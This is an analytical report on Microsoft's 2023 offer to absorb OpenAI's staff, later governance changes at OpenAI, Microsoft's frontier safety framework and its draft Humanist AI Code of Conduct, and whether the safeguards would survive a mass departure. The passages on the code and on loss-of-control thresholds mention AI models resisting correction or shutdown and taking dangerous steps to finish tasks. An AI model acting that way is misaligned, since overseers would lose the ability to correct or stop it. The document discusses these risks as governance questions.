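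Microsoft first gives its most advanced models general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It does so several times during development, before release and then at least every six months. If a model does unusually well, specialists examine it for the dangerous capabilities and try to find the limits of what it can do. They rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, a model rates "high" if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days, and "critical" if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft must then add safeguards until every risk is rated medium or low. If it cannot, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can.

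Microsoft has not set thresholds for two of the five capabilities, loss of control and manipulation. It added both in February 2026 and wrote that it was still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. The promise to pause is hard to apply to these risks because nobody has defined when it takes effect.

Microsoft's executives make the final decision on a release, or can delegate it. The framework is subject to internal audit and to oversight by Microsoft's board. Outside experts do some of the testing, but Microsoft's staff choose when to involve them. The framework is far more detailed than anything Microsoft had published when it made its offer to OpenAI's staff. Unlike OpenAI's guidelines of December 2023, however, it does not give anyone without a duty to shareholders the power to block a release.

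The rules became more important in November 2025, when Suleyman formed a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later he promised that Microsoft would not keep developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He thought this position was new in the industry, although Microsoft had already promised in writing to pause when it could not control a risk.

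On 14 September 2026 Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Suleyman described as a constitution of sorts for its future models. The framework governs decisions by Microsoft's staff, while the code covers how the models should behave. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. It must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, so that it does not take dangerous steps to finish a task. Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027. Microsoft AI has opened the draft to public consultation.

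The code partly fills the gap on loss of control by describing the behaviour Microsoft wants. Establishing that a model would accept shutdown when it matters is much harder, and seven months earlier Microsoft had written that it did not yet know how to test for loss of control before release. The code is also a company policy, which Microsoft can revise freely after the consultation.

### How far Inflection resembles OpenAI

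Unlike OpenAI's board, Inflection agreed to let Microsoft hire its staff. The two companies were already closely connected because Hoffman, a co-founder and director of Inflection, was also on Microsoft's board, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* noted. Inflection's shareholders signed the waiver too. At OpenAI, Microsoft would have been hiring against the wishes of directors who could sue over any confidential material the staff brought with them. The Inflection deal is therefore good evidence that Microsoft could absorb a laboratory quickly, but it does not show how a dispute with an unwilling one would have gone.

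OpenAI also had about 11 times as many employees as Inflection. Microsoft could put 70 people in charge of an existing product. It told the CMA that it had not wanted Pi, its users or its brand. Several hundred people from OpenAI would have arrived with their own research programme and leader, and Microsoft had promised them a separate identity. They would have been harder to supply with computing power and harder for Microsoft's existing reviewers to supervise.

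Unlike OpenAI, Inflection was not controlled by a charity. Its investors had put in money, so Microsoft's payment could compensate them. A payment to OpenAI's nonprofit could have funded its other work but would not have restored the nonprofit's authority over the people building the most advanced models.

Microsoft had to buy a licence from Inflection, but it would not have needed to buy one from OpenAI because it already had one. The Inflection licence was non-exclusive, so the remaining company could earn money by licensing its models to others. If OpenAI's staff had left for Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights would have prevented OpenAI from doing much of that business.

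The cap on model size that would have held back Altman's group applied to Suleyman's team until October 2025. TechRadar reported that Microsoft announced the team's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, at its 2026 Build conference. This was more than two years after the Inflection staff arrived. The cap was probably only one cause of the delay, since the team also worked on consumer products during that time.

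## OpenAI after Altman's return, and whether the offer could work today

Altman's return kept OpenAI's staff together, but several of the safeguards in place in November 2023 disappeared anyway. Within six months OpenAI had closed the investigation into him, given him back his board seat and lost both leaders of its Superalignment team. A fair estimate of the harm that absorption by Microsoft would have done should therefore exclude losses that happened without it.

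### The investigation of Altman

Altman had accepted an investigation as part of the deal for his return. On 8 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers would oversee it and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI released the outcome on 8 March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" rather than to worries about OpenAI's finances, the safety of its products or the speed of its work (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him*, 2024). They also found that Altman's conduct had not made his dismissal necessary, which is weaker than finding that the directors were wrong to dismiss him. Taylor told reporters that the old board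 had acted in good faith but had not anticipated the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again.

Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers separated questions of trust from questions of safety. The two overlap, because some of the old directors' complaints were about whether Altman had told the truth about safety reviews.

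### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same day. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into a planned four years, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

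Other safety researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI who had resigned from his governance job there, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at the company and about 16 remained. If his estimate is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these researchers, though they left over several months and for different employers rather than together for Microsoft.

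### A committee that can stop a release

On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI dissolved the team, its board created a Safety and Security Committee with four members, including Altman. In September the board made the committee independent, left Altman off it, and named Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The members also included D'Angelo, by then the only remaining director from the board that had dismissed Altman.

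The committee can delay a release until OpenAI deals with its concerns. On paper, this is a large improvement over 2023, but there is little public evidence of how the committee uses this power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

### What the attorneys general required

In 2024 OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to change the plan. Under the revised plan, which took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

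Jennings agreed not to object in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only the foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

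Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the corporation's. He may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and must receive the information its directors regularly get. This condition addresses the old board's main complaint, that it could not supervise the company because the chief executive did not keep the board informed, though Kolter still depends on managers to tell the corporation's directors the truth.

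Bonta obtained similar terms in a signed memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to sell material assets or change its mission. The foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. California already supervised charities in 2023, but it had no agreement this specific with OpenAI.

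Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was such an attempt, but its failure supports Weissman's point more than it refutes it. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain considered the result of the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. It attached most importance to the rule that directors must put the mission first on safety.

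That rule covers only safety and security issues, and WilmerHale's lawyers concluded that Altman's dismissal was not about product safety. If the corporation's directors lost trust in a chief executive today, they might have to weigh shareholders' interests before dismissing him. The foundation's directors would not, since their duty is to the mission in every decision. They could replace the corporation's board if it refused to act, but removing him that way would take two steps instead of the one needed in 2023.

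### Losses that would have happened either way

OpenAI would probably have lost the Superalignment team whatever happened in November 2023. Leike objected to the priorities under Altman, who would have set the priorities at Microsoft too. Preparedness would also have lost its leader either way. Aleksander Mądry came back with Altman, but OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. The profit caps would not have applied at Microsoft, and OpenAI dropped them in 2025 anyway.

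Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats because Altman returned. If the staff had left instead, the old directors could have stayed, but the company they oversaw would have had far fewer employees.

Only absorption would have ended the nonprofit's control over the people who build OpenAI's models and prevented everything that later grew out of it. Kolter's committee would have had few new models to review. Jennings and Bonta could have set conditions for what remained of OpenAI, but they would have had little power over Altman's laboratory at Microsoft.

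The nonprofit would also have been much poorer. Its shares in OpenAI and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The nonprofit made only about $41 million in grants that year, so most of the benefit to the public is still to come. Staying independent therefore preserved a lot of value, but much of it did not exist in November 2023, and the directors could not have counted on it when they gave way.

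### Two new contracts with Microsoft

Anyone trying to repeat Microsoft's offer today would do so under different contracts. OpenAI (2025) summarises the new terms that Microsoft and OpenAI signed on the day of the restructuring. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI, which the 2023 licence had excluded. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI achieves AGI first.

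OpenAI's board also lost the final say on whether the company has achieved AGI. If OpenAI declares AGI, a panel of independent experts must verify the claim. This protects Microsoft from a board that declares AGI to cut off Microsoft's rights, but it also removes one of the few contractual powers the nonprofit could have used against Microsoft.

Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, it must stay within limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above what was used to train the leading models of the time. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

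On 27 April 2026 the companies amended their agreement again. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally still appear first on Azure. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI continued to pay Microsoft, and Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*, put those payments at a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

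OpenAI already had contracts with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud before the amendment, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. According to the Vietnamese site index.vn, Amazon promised in February 2026 to put as much as $50 billion into the company, which in turn expanded its $38 billion contract for Amazon's computing by another $100 billion.

### Microsoft's stake today

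At the restructuring, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. The foundation held about 26%, and other investors and current and former employees shared the remaining 47%. The foundation appoints the directors through a special class of stock, so control does not follow these percentages.

In August 2026 the Polish technology site CentrumXP, drawing on Microsoft's annual report, still gave Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as 27%, worth $135 billion. Those figures imply that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, its value at the restructuring, so they are probably out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the round's investors received about 14% of the company, which would have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 23% if it had bought no new shares. According to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly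 raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), Microsoft took part in the March round, so its stake is probably between 23% and 27%.

OpenAI was raising money again in November 2026, at the $1.25 trillion valuation in Deutscher's title. At that valuation, Microsoft's stake would be worth between $290 billion and $340 billion.

### The cost of matching the staff's equity

Microsoft's 2023 estimate of $25 billion was 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. If unvested equity were 29% of OpenAI's value today, matching it would cost about $250 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, ten times the 2023 estimate. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would cost about $360 billion.

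The true figure could be very different, mainly because the 2023 estimate probably included vested units as well as unvested ones. The staff's share has also shrunk as OpenAI has sold stock to investors. Current employees' unvested shares are very unlikely to make up 29% of the company, since everyone except Microsoft and the foundation held only 47% combined a year ago. The table's two lower percentages are illustrations, not reported figures.

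| Share of OpenAI that Microsoft would have to match | At $852 billion | At $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 29%, the ratio in 2023 | $247 billion | $363 billion |
| 15% | $128 billion | $188 billion |
| 7% | $60 billion | $88 billion |

Even 7% would cost more than twice the 2023 estimate. OpenAI has also grown from about 770 employees to several thousand. Split among 5,000 people, for example, $247 billion would average $49 million each, though the stakes of a few early employees would again distort the average. Brockman's $30 billion stake alone was about 3.5% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation.

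OpenAI's share price would fall as soon as a mass departure looked likely, because investors value the company on the assumption that its staff will stay. Employees would want Microsoft to match the earlier price, while Microsoft would prefer to pay the lower one. Competition from other employers could force Microsoft to pay more than either. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

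*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, in the quarter that ended in September 2026. Microsoft's total revenue that quarter was therefore about $91 billion. At that rate, $247 billion would be about eight months' revenue, while the $25 billion of 2023 was about six weeks' revenue at the time. Hiring only a few hundred senior researchers would cost less and do nearly as much damage to OpenAI.

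### What has become easier

Microsoft is no longer barred from pursuing AGI or bound by the cap on model size, so it could now put OpenAI's researchers to work on their old research programme without renegotiating first. It also has a longer licence, so the researchers could keep using the models they had built.

Employees can leave on better terms than in 2023. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the provisions that had let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign exit agreements. Staff now hold ordinary stock, which is easier for another company to value than the profit participation units they held before.

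In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which it plans for 2027. Once its shares trade and any initial ban on insider sales has ended, employees will be able to sell vested stock freely and will lose only their unvested stock if they resign. Until then, the listing could have the same effect as the tender offer of November 2023, on a much larger scale. If the directors dismissed Altman a few months before it, thousands of employees would have a financial reason to demand his return.

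### What has become harder

Hiring away OpenAI's staff would hurt Microsoft much more now than in 2023. Back then, Microsoft had committed $13 billion and depended on OpenAI mainly as a supplier of models. Today OpenAI is also one of its largest customers, and Microsoft's stake in it is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That value depends on OpenAI's staff, so Microsoft's own shareholders would be the first to suffer if it hired them away. Nadella could still argue, as he did in 2023, that hiring them was better than losing them to a competitor, but only if they were already determined to leave.

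Microsoft is also no longer the obvious destination. Because its licence is not exclusive, OpenAI could now grant similar rights to Amazon, which already has a large investment to protect. Suleyman has his own superintelligence team at Microsoft, and Nadella would have to decide whether Altman would be Suleyman's peer, boss or subordinate.

OpenAI's staff would be harder to move as a group today. Murati left in September 2024 and founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab, and several other leaders of the 2023 revolt have also left. In the coordination game, the tipping point with an informal promise of jobs was 308 people, or 40% of staff. In a company of 5,000, that share would be 2,000 people. The most important researchers are a smaller group and know one another better, so they could still organise quickly.

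Regulators would be better prepared, since the CMA could rely on its Inflection decision, but a review could still come too late to reverse the move.

OpenAI now has several computing suppliers, so Microsoft could no longer put it under pressure simply by being slow to deliver capacity. But by July 2026, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cited, OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, about 13 times its net annualised revenue of $50 billion. If it lost its best researchers, it would struggle to pay, and its suppliers would join the staff and investors in pressing the board to settle.

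Microsoft is therefore unlikely to repeat its offer to hire everyone. But employees could still threaten to resign together, as they did in their letter, because they need only a believable place to go and several companies could now provide one. The foundation's directors would also have much more to lose by holding out than they did in 2023, when Toner could argue that a charity had no investment to protect. They now oversee about $167 billion meant for charitable purposes, most of it in OpenAI stock, and a mass resignation could destroy much of it in a week.

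### Whether the safeguards would survive a mass departure

The 2025 conditions protect OpenAI's safeguards well against formal changes to the company. Its managers cannot sell the business, rewrite its mission or move the safety committee without involving the foundation or the attorneys general. If Microsoft tried to buy OpenAI outright, Bonta's office would have 21 days to examine the deal, and a notice sent on a weekend would count only from the next business day.

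A mass resignation would not trigger any of this. The California memorandum has no clause about staff leaving together, and employees who resign and take new jobs have not sold OpenAI's assets or changed who controls it. The 2023 crisis lasted five days, about a quarter of the notice period. Microsoft might need the foundation's approval if it asked OpenAI to waive legal claims, as it did with Inflection, because a waiver that valuable could count as a material asset. Microsoft could avoid the question by hiring without a waiver and accepting the legal risk.

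The safety committee would also lose its authority over the researchers if they moved to a laboratory owned by Microsoft, because that authority extends only to the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". The foundation is entitled to free help from the corporation's employees and free access to the corporation's technology. After a mass departure, it would still have access to the technology, but few of the people who understood it would be left to help.

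The foundation could reduce this risk by selling some of its shares after the listing and investing the proceeds elsewhere. It could then pay for safety research, replacement staff or a lawsuit even if OpenAI's value collapsed, and its directors would have less reason to give in to a threat.

Only one published safeguard applies to the technology rather than to OpenAI. The October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft would have to meet this requirement regardless of who worked there, for as long as it relied on OpenAI's models. The companies have not published what the guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate. The requirement also would not cover a model that OpenAI's former researchers built from scratch at Microsoft.
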